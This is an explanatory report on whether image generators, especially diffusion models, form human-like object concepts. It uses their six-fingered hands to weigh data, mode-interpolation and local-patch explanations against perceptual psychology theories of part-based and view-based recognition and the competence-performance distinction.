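# Testing whether generative models learn human-like object concepts with experiments from perceptual psychology

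## What would it mean for an image generator to have a human-like concept of an object?

An image generator is a program that makes pictures, today mostly from a written description called a prompt. It is one kind of generative model, which learns from many examples to produce new ones of the same sort. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test these programs with the experiments that perceptual psychologists use on people. They want to find out whether a program that can draw a convincing chair has learned something like what people know about chairs. This knowledge, usually called an object concept, is whatever lets someone recognise a kind of object, draw it, compare it with other things and reason about it.

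The best-known example is the hand. Generators that drew faces well still drew hands badly. *Annotated Hands for Generative Models* (Yang, Gandhi and Turk, 2024) lists the usual faults: too many or too few fingers, a left hand in place of a right one, and joints that bend the wrong way. A model that draws a six-fingered hand may have learned how skin, nails and knuckles look next to one another without having any concept of a hand as a palm with four fingers and a thumb. Or it may have the concept but draw badly. Few adults can draw a good hand from memory, even though they know how many fingers a hand has.

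The picture alone is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them requires some understanding of how the generator made the picture and of what people know about hands, which is less settled than one might expect.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove the noise in many steps. Training runs in the opposite direction and begins by spoiling good pictures. Take a clean image x_0, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values, and mix it with a list of random numbers e of the same length, drawn from a bell curve. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, give or take a letter, the result after t steps of spoiling is

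x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 - a_t) e

The number a_t starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows. At a_t = 0.64 the mixture holds 0.8 of the image and 0.6 of the noise, and a large hand would still be visible through the grain. At a_t = 0.01 it holds a tenth of the image and almost the full strength of the noise, and the hand has all but gone. (The square roots are there so that the overall spread of the pixel values stays about the same throughout.)

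A neural network then learns to undo the damage. It receives x_t and the step t, without x_0 or e, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the true e, over a great many images and all levels of noise. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean picture, because the formula can run backwards:

predicted x_0 = (x_t - sqrt(1 - a_t) × estimated e) / sqrt(a_t)

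To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, predicts the clean picture, and mixes noise back in at a slightly lower level than before. It repeats this until no noise remains. Early diffusion models took about a thousand such steps. Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network could skip most of them and work 10 to 50 times faster. Their method can also run without adding randomness along the way, in which case the starting noise determines the finished picture. The same network, given the same prompt, may therefore draw a hand with five fingers from one starting point and six from another, so we need to look at many pictures to tell what it has learned.

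What the network learns can also be described in terms of a score, and later research relies on this description. The score of an image is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels makes the image more probable fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as showing how to nudge a sample towards likelier regions. For one known clean image, x_t follows a bell curve centred on sqrt(a_t) x_0 with variance 1 - a_t. The gradient of the log of that curve is -(x_t - sqrt(a_t) x_0) / (1 - a_t), which equals -e / sqrt(1 - a_t), where e is the added noise. Many clean images could lie behind x_t, so with a squared-error objective the network's best answer is the average of e over all of them, each weighted by how probable it is given x_t. Dividing that average by -sqrt(1 - a_t) gives the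 score of the noisy images at step t.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) credits Hyvärinen with the idea of learning a score and Vincent with connecting it to denoising. The score is useful because it gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable without requiring the probability itself, which would mean adding up over every possible image.

"Probable" here means probable given the training pictures, blurred by the noise of that step. When there is a prompt, the network also takes the text as input, and the direction leads towards images that are probable given those words. The objective contains no rule about fingers, so if a network has learned that hands have five, it did so because that helped it predict noise. Pictures also take shape from coarse to fine, as Lai and colleagues put it, so one would expect the rough shape of a hand to appear before the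 edges of its fingers.

This report also discusses two other kinds of system. An autoregressive image generator builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces it has already made. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so researchers can ask it how many fingers a hand has without having it draw a hand.

### Theories of how people represent parts

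Psychologists have studied how people recognise objects much more than how people draw them. This matters when researchers test an image generator against psychological theories.

Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, proposed that shapes be recognized using a structural description, which represents an object as an arrangement of parts. Its coordinates would be fixed to the object, so that the description stays the same when the viewer moves, and its units would be solid volumes of different sizes. The description would be divided into modules, each containing one axis for the whole shape, a few axes for its main components, and pointers to modules that describe those components in more detail. Six numbers, each with a tolerance, specify how one axis is placed relative to another, so the description can be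 exact about where an arm joins the body but vague about which way it points.

Their argument repeatedly uses the hand as an example. Left and right hands are mirror images, so any description that distinguishes them must include where the fingers and thumb lie relative to each other. A stick figure with sticks the size of arms and legs leaves out the fingers. Without modules, a description would give the relation between two neighbouring fingers no more weight than the relation between a finger and the nose. A module for the hand would give the number of fingers directly, as the number of finger axes. Such a module is a part-whole abstraction, a representation of which parts an object has, how many there are, and how they are arranged, independent of any one view. People who say that a generator "doesn't know what a hand is" usually seem to mean that it lacks something like this.

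*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) offered experiments, which Marr and Nishihara had not, and a smaller set of parts. Biederman proposed that people build objects out of at most 36 simple volumes, or "geons", such as blocks, cylinders and cones. The eye can tell geons apart by properties of their edges that survive most changes of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, or whether two edges are parallel. The arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves. For example, a cylinder with an arc attached to its side is a cup, but with the arc on top it is a pail. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Support for Biederman's recognition-by-components theory*, shows that an aeroplane of nine components is still recognisable from two of them, and that people could name damaged line drawings when the connections between neighbouring parts were spared, but not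 when those connections were destroyed.

Two details of Biederman's theory complicate a simple reading of the six-fingered hand. First, the theory allows partial matches, because people recognise a chair with a missing leg. A hand with an extra finger should therefore still count as a hand. Second, Biederman wrote in a footnote that people probably don't pick out individual bristles on a hairbrush or keys on a typewriter before they recognise the object. He suggested that vision treats such regions statistically, as texture. He didn't put fingers in this class, and a hand has far fewer fingers than a brush has bristles. Still, even the theory most committed to parts allows that people can know an object well without knowing how many bristles or keys it has.

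In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) proposed a way to find the parts of a shape before knowing what the shape is. Their minima rule divides the shape where its surface bends inwards most sharply. When two solids interpenetrate at random, they practically always meet in an inward crease, as a candle does with a cake, so an inward crease is a good sign that one part stops there and another starts. The notches between the fingers of a hand are such creases. Hoffman and Richards also used the hand to explain why parts work better than templates. A template of an outstretched hand matches a fist very poorly, whereas a list of parts can keep the shape of each finger and let the pose vary.

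The rule also explains an illusion in which a line drawing of a staircase flips between two readings. After the flip, two dots that appeared to lie on one step appear to lie on two different steps, because the creases that looked inward now look outward. But Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman point out in *Parsing silhouettes* that, for an outline, the rule determines only where cuts begin, not where they go. They suggest that people prefer the shortest cut.

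In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) took attributes that people had listed for everyday categories at three levels, such as furniture, table and kitchen table, and counted how many were parts. Parts made up 20 per cent of the attributes at the most general level, 64 per cent at the middle level, where people most naturally name things, and 60 per cent at the most specific level. Judges had edited these lists for consistency. In the raw lists, parts made up 38 per cent at the most general level, so the increase was smaller but still present. Part names also tend to convey both appearance and function. A handle, for example, is long and thin, and it is for holding. The attributes sometimes specified number too, and those for a chair included both "legs" and "four legs".

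### The case for stored views

Psychologists disagree about whether people recognise objects using an inner model of their parts, so it is unclear whether a generator would need such a model to have a human-like concept of an object. A rival school holds that people largely compare objects with remembered views, which are more like a collection of pictures than a three-dimensional model. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) set out the evidence in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* If people stored one description fixed to the object, they should recognise it just as easily from a new viewpoint, as long as they could make out the parts.

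Tarr and Pinker tested this with novel shapes made of similar parts in different arrangements, so that no single feature identified an object. People learned to name three or four of the shapes from one viewpoint, then practised naming them from a few other viewpoints. At first they were slower the further an object was rotated from the view they had learned, but with practice the difference nearly disappeared. In a surprise test with viewpoints they had never practised, naming times again rose with the distance from the nearest familiar view. People had apparently learned several views of each object and used the closest one to recognise it, rather than forming a single description that didn't depend on viewpoint.

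Defending the structural view, Biederman and Bar (1999) maintain that a change of view has little or no effect on recognition as long as the same distinctive geons remain equally easy to make out. Much of the impairment would then come from objects whose parts are hard to tell apart. Bülthoff and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the task matters, since viewpoint often has little effect on telling a cup from a dog but usually has a considerable effect on telling one car model from another. In *Visual Object Recognition*, a review of two decades of this work, Peissig and Tarr (2007) concluded that the field still had no comprehensive theory.

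If the view-based school is even partly right, much of human recognition relies on how objects look from particular viewpoints. A common complaint about diffusion models is that they have learned only this kind of information about hands, because they train on flat pictures. People surely know more, since they can count their fingers in the dark, but the recognition experiments don't show that they use this extra knowledge when they see a hand.

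### Behaviour, representation and computation

"Human-like" can mean that a model behaves like a person, represents objects like a person, or computes like a person. A model behaves like a person if it gives the same responses to the same task, including the same mistakes. Some tests of this check whether the model relies on shape or texture when the two conflict. A model represents objects like a person if its internal states distinguish and group the same things. Measures of representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same things in the same way, are used to assess this. A model computes like a person if it gets from input to output by the same steps. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another, and the hand is a good example of how a model can be human-like in one sense but not in another.

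An image generator could learn from millions of photographs of hands and produce new ones by blending those closest to the prompt. It would always draw five fingers in familiar poses, as a competent person would, without necessarily representing "five" or "finger". It might then be unable to draw a hand with the ring finger missing. Bülthoff and colleagues raise a similar caution about people: someone who recognises an object equally well from every side may have a single description that doesn't depend on viewpoint, or may have stored enough views to cover the gaps.

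On a charitable reading, an image generator that draws a six-fingered hand represents hands much as people do but makes a mistake when drawing them. Its internal states might distinguish hands by the number and arrangement of their fingers, while the process that turns those states into pixels adds or loses a finger. Being able to extract the number of fingers from the network is only weak evidence for this, because someone could also work out the number from the pixels of a photograph. Marr and Nishihara drew a useful distinction between implicit and explicit descriptions. A description made of thousands of small surface patches contains an arm only implicitly, and extracting the arm takes much further analysis, whereas a description with a single stick for the arm makes it explicit. The evidence is stronger if the number of fingers can be extracted with little analysis and the network itself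 uses that number when it draws.

Computation is the hardest of the three to establish, even for people. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brings together roughly equal numbers of researchers from two opposed camps. Both camps agree that the brain estimates hidden facts about a scene, such as the size or category of an object, but they disagree about how. When a person sees a hand, the brain might pass the image through a series of stages that end in "left hand, palm up". Or it might try out candidate hands, work out what image each would produce, and keep the one that fits. Both processes could produce the same description and the same spoken answer. Peissig and Tarr report a case of this sort. People behaved in nearly identical ways when recognising turned objects and when judging whether a turned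 object was left- or right-handed, so researchers had supposed that the two tasks shared a mechanism, but brain imaging showed that they drew on entirely different brain areas.

The second of those accounts of vision is also called generative, but the shared word is no reason to think that an image generator works like the brain. Peters and colleagues distinguish a model of how probable different images are from a model of the causes that produce them. Diffusion training requires only the first. Experiments are needed to determine whether an image generator also learns to represent anything like bones and joints.

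Finally, a model could share the human computation and nothing else. Suppose people recognise hands by comparing them with the nearest stored views, as view-based theories claim, and a model does the same. If the model's stored views all come from photographs of people in mittens, it will group hands in ways no person would and get the number of fingers wrong, despite using the human method.

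## Why do image generators draw hands with the wrong number of fingers?

In *Prompt-Propose-Verify*, Juneja and Kumar (2023) used SDXL, an open diffusion model released that year, to make 100 pictures of hands in various poses and holding various objects. They could count the visible fingers in 97 of the pictures, and the most common number was six.

A hundred pictures from one model is a small sample, but the direction of the error is informative. Photographs of hands often show fewer than five fingers, because a cup or the rest of the hand hides some of them. A model that only copied how these photographs look ought to draw too few fingers more often than too many. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a counting error as a clear image with the wrong number of objects or parts. For hands from large generators, whose training pictures outsiders can't inspect, it counts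 only six or more fingers as an error, because real photographs often show fewer than five but almost never show more.

Some researchers blame the training pictures for the wrong number of fingers. Others blame the way a network fills the gaps between those pictures, or the small area of a picture that it takes into account at once.

### Hands in the training pictures

Yang and colleagues suggest reasons why hands are hard to learn. A training set may contain few hands, and they often take up only a small part of the picture. A hand has 15 joints that can each bend to many angles, and unlike a face or a house, it has no usual upright position. The four fingers also look much alike, which could make it hard to learn how many there are and to tell a left hand from a right one. Juneja and Kumar add that the captions in popular training sets don't describe what the fingers are doing.

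All of this could be true without being the cause. One test is to improve the training data and see whether the hands improve. Juneja and Kumar trained SDXL further on about 10,000 generated pictures of hands, each with a caption describing the position of the fingers, after a second model had filtered out the bad pictures. Five people then rated six hand pictures from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.7 to 3.8. ImageReward, an automatic estimate of how much people would like a picture, rose from 0.44 to 0.51. It was only 0.18 without the detailed captions, and 0.35 with ordinary photographs captioned only "hands". This suggests that more pictures of hands were not enough without detailed descriptions. But six pictures are very few, and Juneja and Kumar report no finger count after the extra training. They also think that automatic scores are poor at telling good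 hands from bad.

Yang and colleagues added three channels to the usual red, green and blue of each training picture. The new channels contain a drawing of the hand's skeleton. One gives each finger its own shade of grey, another shades the segments from palm to fingertip, and the third marks the hand as left or right. The generator has to produce all six channels, and the finger channel is meant to help it learn when to stop adding fingers. They tested this on StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. With just under 10,000 real photographs for training, the extra channels raised a hand detector's average confidence in the generated hands from 0.43 to 0.69. However, this detector always places 21 points, enough for five fingers, even on a picture with no hand in it, so a clear hand with six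 fingers could score well.

Researchers can also remove these difficulties and see whether the errors persist. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model only on 5,000 photographs of hands. The photographs came from a collection in which 190 people open and close their fingers against a white background, so no hand holds an object or appears in the corner of a larger scene. The model's pictures were sharp, but some hands still had too few fingers and others had six to eight. Of 130 generated pictures that the researchers labelled by eye, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few.

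Held objects and tiny hands therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment didn't remove the joints or the similar-looking fingers, and 5,000 pictures is a small training set compared with those of commercial generators.

### Blending between training examples

Aithal and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call mode interpolation. They claim that diffusion models generate samples between neighbouring modes (clusters of likely examples), even when the training data contain nothing there.

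Their simplest demonstration uses single numbers instead of pictures. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Nearly every number lies within 0.15 of a centre. The halfway point 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so the training data contain practically no numbers near it. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and drew 100 million samples from it, some of which fell in the gaps between the three clusters.

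The score, the direction in which a sample becomes more probable, shows why. For a single bell curve, it is the distance from the sample to the centre divided by the variance, which here is 0.0025. For several curves, it is the average of their individual scores, each weighted by how probable that curve is given the sample. At 1.49, the curve around 1 has 98 per cent of the weight and the score is about -189. At 1.51, the curve around 2 has 98 per cent of the weight and the score is about +189. The correct score therefore reverses within a distance of 0.02.

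A neural network has trouble with a jump like that and learns a gentler slope. Suppose it spreads the reversal evenly over the range from 1.3 to 1.7. A sample that reaches 1.55 near the end of the process should get a push of 180 towards 2, but it gets a push of only 30, and the process may end before it arrives. When Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score against the correct one, they found this kind of smoothing, most visibly in the last 20 of 1,000 steps. (At earlier steps the added noise blurs the clusters together, and the correct score is itself smooth.)

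They also ran the process with the correct score in place of the learned one, and the in-between samples disappeared. This is good evidence that the network's approximation of the score, not the sampling procedure alone, causes the errors in this example. More training data reduced the errors, as did more distance between clusters. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a grid, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbours.

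In their next experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 black-and-white images, each 64 pixels square. An image could contain a triangle in the left column, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right. Each shape was present half the time and never more than once. About 5 per cent of the images that the trained model produced contained the same shape twice. When they trained new models on the output of old ones, this share grew rapidly with each generation, so six-fingered hands in later training sets could make the problem worse.

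Averaging a picture of a square near the top with one of a square near the bottom gives two faint grey squares. The model drew two solid ones, so its picture isn't a blend in the way that 1.5 is. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the blending happens inside the network. They recorded the activity of its narrowest layer for many images and reduced these recordings to a two-dimensional map. The images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. Maps of this sort keep close neighbours together but distort larger distances, so this position is at most weak evidence of blending.

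The evidence is even weaker for hands. Every person in the training photographs had five fingers, so averaging the number of fingers in two photographs still gives five. The network would have to blend finger positions instead. If two photographs differ in where the ring finger points, and the network represents each position separately, a state between them might include both positions, giving six fingers, or neither, giving four. This explanation is reasonable, but Aithal and colleagues didn't map the hand model's internal states to check it. They write that the six to eight fingers are "in some ways" analogous to the two squares, and most of the argument depends on that analogy.

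The rest of it comes from a detector. Aithal and colleagues measure how much the model's prediction of the finished picture wavers over a chosen stretch of steps:

wavering = average over the steps of (prediction at that step - mean prediction)²

A high value marks the picture as a probable error. With the single numbers, filtering by this value using the last 15 steps removed 95 per cent of the in-between samples and kept 98 per cent of the good ones. With the shapes, it removed 95 per cent of the errors and kept 95 per cent of the good samples. On the 130 labelled pictures from the hand model, it removed 80 per cent of the errors and kept 81 per cent of the good hands.

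The most informative steps come at the end only for the numbers. For the shapes, they run from step 850 to step 700, counting down from 1,000. For hands that come out faulty, the predictions waver between about steps 900 and 600. The mixture still contains more noise than image at that stage, so trouble with the number of fingers seems to begin long before any finger has a visible edge.

The detector's success on hands does not prove that mode interpolation is at work there too, although Aithal and colleagues regard it as proof. We would expect a sample caught between two poses to waver, but we would expect the same of a picture that is hard for some other reason. Even the doubled squares have another possible explanation, since a network that draws the top and bottom of the middle column independently would sometimes put a square in both.

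### Pictures assembled from small patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025) develop that idea in detail in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They start by noting that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would never draw anything new. Such a model would follow the ideal score, which points towards a weighted average of the training pictures that could lie behind the noise. As the noisy picture moves towards one of these candidates, that candidate becomes more probable and gets more weight in the average, until the others no longer matter. The process ends on an exact copy of a training picture.

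A perfect model trained on five-fingered hands would therefore draw neither six-fingered hands nor original five-fingered ones. Real models can draw both because the network fails to learn the ideal score, so explaining the extra fingers requires explaining how it fails.

The networks that Kamb and Ganguli study are convolutional. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited window of pixels around it and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. They worked out the best score that a network with these two restrictions could learn. The reasoning is the same as for whole pictures, but with less to go on. For each pixel, the network has only the noisy patch around it. The candidates are now all the patches of that size in the training set, from any picture and (because the rule is the same everywhere) from any position. Each candidate gets a weight W, which shrinks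 with its distance D from the noisy patch:

W is proportional to exp(-D² / (2(1 - a_t)))

As before, a_t sets how much of the image survives at step t. D is measured after shrinking the candidate by sqrt(a_t), as the noising process would, and the weights for one pixel add up to 1. The score at that pixel is the sum, over all candidates, of

W × (sqrt(a_t) × centre of the candidate - noisy pixel) / (1 - a_t)

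So each pixel moves towards the centre values of the patches that best match its surroundings. Pixels far apart have separate weights, so patches from different training pictures can have the most influence in different places. The finished picture is a mosaic in which every small area resembles some training picture, though the whole may not resemble any of them.

Their smallest example has just two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. A network with access to the whole picture would produce only those two. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, write out the local rule for this case. With black as -1 and white as +1, the predicted clean value of a pixel comes to

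tanh(sqrt(a_t) × sum of the noisy pixels in the window / (1 - a_t))

where tanh is a curve that passes through 0 and levels off at -1 and +1. Suppose the nine pixels in a window add up to 0.9. Early in the process, at a_t = 0.01, the prediction is 0.09, barely lighter than mid-grey. At a_t = 0.64 it is 0.96, which is almost white. If the nine pixels in some other window add up to -0.9, that part of the picture heads for black just as firmly, and nothing in the rule connects the two. The result is a picture with regions of both colours, in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own 3-by-3 window.

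Neogi and Iqbal trained a small convolutional network on two such pictures, and it too drew patches of both colours. They also calculated that agreement between pixels spreads outwards in the early steps, then stops at a distance proportional to the width of the window.

If we replace black and white with "leg" and "gap", we get trousers with the wrong number of legs. Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, and the networks drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Their formula, which needs no training, produced the same faults from the same starting noise. The window shrinks as the picture takes shape. It is less than about 5 pixels wide in roughly the last third of the process, and 3 pixels wide in the final steps. Each area then develops into leg or background with no information about how many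 legs there are elsewhere, and Kamb and Ganguli attribute the extra limbs to this.

The formula closely matches the network. Kamb and Ganguli compared 100 pictures per dataset and computed r², the share of the variation between pixels that the formula accounts for. For their simpler network, run for 150 steps, the median r² was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.94 on clothes, 0.95 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and 0.96 on faces. The ideal score, which can only copy, reached between 0.42 and 0.68 on the same pictures. With 20 steps, the formula's medians were slightly lower, from 0.90 to 0.94. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory that predicts the width of the window at each step, so they measured it from the trained networks and fed it into the formula.

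Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which let every region of a picture influence every other, but the theory leaves these out. Kamb and Ganguli still compared its predictions with pictures from a ready-made attention model for CIFAR-10 and found a median r² of about 0.77, against 0.48 for the copying baseline (0.75 against 0.47 with 20 steps). Some of the attention model's pictures were as incoherent as the theory's mosaics, while others were coherent and looked nothing like them. Most often the model drew a recognisable object that seemed to have been carved out of the mosaic, with a cleaner outline and a smoother background.

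An r² of 0.77 is impressive for a theory applied where its assumptions fail, but it is weak evidence that two pictures show the same number of fingers. Large areas of light and dark dominate a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and a finger covers few pixels, so two pictures could agree very well on that measure and still differ by a finger.

Strictly speaking, the theory also applies only to small convolutional networks and pictures about 30 pixels wide, without prompts, so its account of SDXL's hands is an extrapolation. The hand model of Aithal and colleagues had attention layers and still drew extra fingers, so the ability to connect distant regions of an image doesn't guarantee the right number of fingers.

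### Does the narrow window come from the network or from the photographs?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the narrow window to the design of the network. Lukoianov and colleagues disagree in *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (2025). Their argument, as summarised in Mirafzali and Marinescu's survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (November 2026), starts from the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise from a picture using only weighted sums of pixels. The filter depends on each pixel's average brightness and on how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together much more than distant ones, so the filter relies mostly on a pixel's neighbours, even though its design doesn't restrict it to them. In photographs of aligned faces, distant pixels are also informative, so the filter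 draws on a wider area.

Trained networks follow the same pattern. Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the pixel statistics of a training set too faintly to see, and the networks trained on it came to rely on different areas. The Wiener filter predicted the pictures from trained networks better than earlier formulas built on the ideal score. Using the data to set the window in Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave even more accurate predictions.

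In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (May 2026), Levine and Weiss replied that neither side's explanation is sufficient. They trained variants of a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. All the variants were trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and run from the same starting noise. With the usual three stages of shrinking, the network drew new and fairly realistic faces. With four stages it mostly copied training pictures, and with two it drew badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, roughly the amount of information the network holds about each location, blurred the faces. Changing how the network treats the borders of the picture made it ignore where in the picture a feature belongs.

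All the variants used the same data, so the statistics of the data alone can't explain why one copies and another distorts. The width of the window alone can't explain it either, because the standard network and the versions with fewer channels or altered borders all have the same maximum window but draw very different faces.

This is convincing for small training sets, and Levine and Weiss acknowledge that using only 1,000 pictures is a limitation. With more data, the design may matter less. Mirafzali and Marinescu report work by Zhang and colleagues in which diffusion models with different designs drew nearly the same pictures from the same starting noise, including new ones. Mirafzali and Marinescu treat design and data as complementary, which seems right because the two sides partly answer different questions. Lukoianov and colleagues explain why a network comes to rely on nearby pixels,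 and Levine and Weiss explain what else about the network affects the picture.

The distinction matters for fingers because the data-based account uses only relations between pairs of pixels. Levine and Weiss prove that a model restricted to weighted sums, such as the Wiener filter, generates pictures from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same averages and pairwise relations as the training data. Two training sets that match on these give the same output, even if they differ in other ways. Pairs of pixels probably don't determine the number of fingers on hands in many poses. The Wiener filter may explain where a network gets its information, but a network that reliably draws five fingers must be using more than pairwise relations.

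### The steps at which distant parts have to agree

A narrow window does harm only at stages of generation when distant parts of the picture carry information about a pixel that nearby parts don't. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, measured when this happens. They took one pixel, a ring of pixels around it and everything beyond the ring, and estimated how much information the far region adds about the pixel once the ring is known. It adds nothing in pure noise and very little in a clean picture, where the ring nearly determines the pixel, but it adds a good deal at noise levels in between. For handwritten digits, the amount peaks at t of about 0.3 to 0.4, where t is the proportion of noise in the mixture. Pictures of clothes showed a similar transition.

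They then swapped networks partway through. A network with a window 7 pixels wide, used for the whole process, drew no recognisable digits. When they used a full-picture network between t = 0.2 and t = 0.5 and the narrow one everywhere else, the digits were as good as those from the full-picture network alone. When they used the narrow network only in that interval, many digits were unrecognisable. Hu and colleagues conclude that local networks must fail in this interval. Their theorem shows only that a local network is enough when the influence of distant pixels falls off quickly. The evidence for the failure comes from the experiments, which are unusually direct because they change only one part of the process.

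This seems to contradict Kamb and Ganguli, who blame the narrow window at the end. Hu and colleagues say a narrow window at the end is harmless once the middle has gone well. But the two papers measure time differently, so their timings are easier to compare by noise level. Kamb and Ganguli's window falls below about 5 pixels when the noise is roughly half as strong as the image. Hu and colleagues' peak occurs when the noise is about 0.4 to 0.7 times as strong as the image. The disagreement may therefore be small, because the convolutional networks narrow their windows at about the time when distant information is most needed, and the extra leg forms then.

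The faulty hands that Aithal and colleagues studied began to waver earlier, when the noise was stronger than the image. Image size could explain part of that difference, because the hand images were 128 pixels wide and coarse shapes in a larger image remain visible under more noise. Nobody has yet run the swap experiment on hands.

### What the explanations imply about parts

If poor data are to blame, a generator may be able to learn the parts of a hand from better data. The extra channels that Yang and colleagues added, which represent the hand's skeleton, resemble the hand module that Marr and Nishihara described. The generator improved when it had to draw this skeleton as well as the hand, which suggests that it hadn't learned as much from photographs alone, but doesn't show that photographs could never be enough.

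If mode interpolation does occur in hands, it is too strong to say that the network "doesn't know what a hand is." A blend can only contain the same finger in two positions if the network represents fingers as things that have positions. Such a network would represent the parts of a hand and something about their arrangement, but not the constraint that there are five fingers.

The patch theory implies the least. On this theory, the network doesn't represent fingers in the last steps, only areas of skin with edges that fit their neighbours. It treats a hand as a texture in which the number of parts doesn't matter, which is how Biederman thought people treat the bristles of a hairbrush. When a hand does have five fingers, the number would come from earlier steps, when the window was wider.

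The results of Hu and colleagues suggest looking for part structure in those middle steps, where a network with access to the whole picture does something that a local one can't. But that may not involve parts. A network could get the number of trouser legs right just by settling the coarse layout of light and dark, because a layout with two dark bars already has two legs. A hand with bent and overlapping fingers is harder, since the same coarse layout could belong to a hand with four, five or six fingers.

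## Does a wrong drawing show that the concept is missing?

Some people take a six-fingered hand as proof that a generator has no concept of a hand. They assume that anyone who knows a hand has five fingers would draw it with five, and conclude that a generator that draws six doesn't know this.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the claim about the generator needs qualifying. The hand model of Aithal and colleagues, for instance, drew the right number of fingers more often than not. So the argument works only if someone who knows the number draws it correctly practically every time. That is a strong claim about how knowing relates to drawing, and it doesn't hold when people draw bicycles.

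### Drawing a bicycle from memory

Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They were psychology students, prospective students and parents visiting the University of Liverpool, and most of them rarely or never cycled. Lawson counted only mistakes that would severely impair a real bicycle, such as a frame that joins the front wheel to the back one and makes steering impossible. At least one such mistake was made by 44 per cent of the participants. They most often went wrong with the chain, which should run around the pedals and the back wheel. Some 36 per cent drew it incorrectly, usually by looping it around both wheels.

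Poor drawing skill explains little of this. When the same people had to pick the correct bicycle from four pictures, 40 per cent made at least one mistake. Lawson told a second group, of 94 people, that wobbly lines didn't matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do. They did worse, with 60 per cent making a drawing error and 55 per cent picking a wrong picture. Lawson attributes most of the difference to the larger share of women in that group, since men made fewer errors throughout. Among 68 cycling enthusiasts, the figures were 9 and 13 per cent.

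Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to ride. They could surely also recognise a bicycle in the street, so their drawings don't show that they had no concept of one. But the wrong choices suggest that the drawings reflected real gaps in knowledge, and that many people don't know where the chain goes. Lawson concludes that most people's understanding of bicycles is sketchy and shallow. A wrong drawing can therefore reveal one missing piece of knowledge while the rest of the concept is in place. The same could be true of a generator that draws a hand with six fingers.

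People also make drawing errors that don't come from ignorance. In *Errors in drawing*, Chamberlain and Wagemans reviewed research on perception, movement and memory to find out why most adults make mistakes when they draw objects or scenes from life. For example, someone may draw a sitter's eyes too high on the head despite looking at the sitter and having seen thousands of other heads.

### Competence and performance

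Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to Chomsky's work on language. A native speaker of English who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

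Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make the same allowances. One way is to put people under the machine's constraints. Some recognition models, which label images rather than produce them, confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, calling one set of grey bars a crossword puzzle. These models have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes such answers less bizarre than they look. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the models more often than chance would predict.

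Researchers can also give the machine human limitations. Changes to an image that are too faint for people to see can make a recognition model label a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues placed an imitation of the human retina in front of several such models and searched for changes that still made them mislabel images. These changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least when they saw it briefly.

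This distinction could be used to excuse any failure. To guard against that, Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the failure persists. For example, chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks nine convolutional networks similarly lacked the underlying ability to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. They had only two possible answers, as people did, yet they performed at or near chance. Those networks are old, so the example is now more useful for illustrating the method than for judging what models can do.

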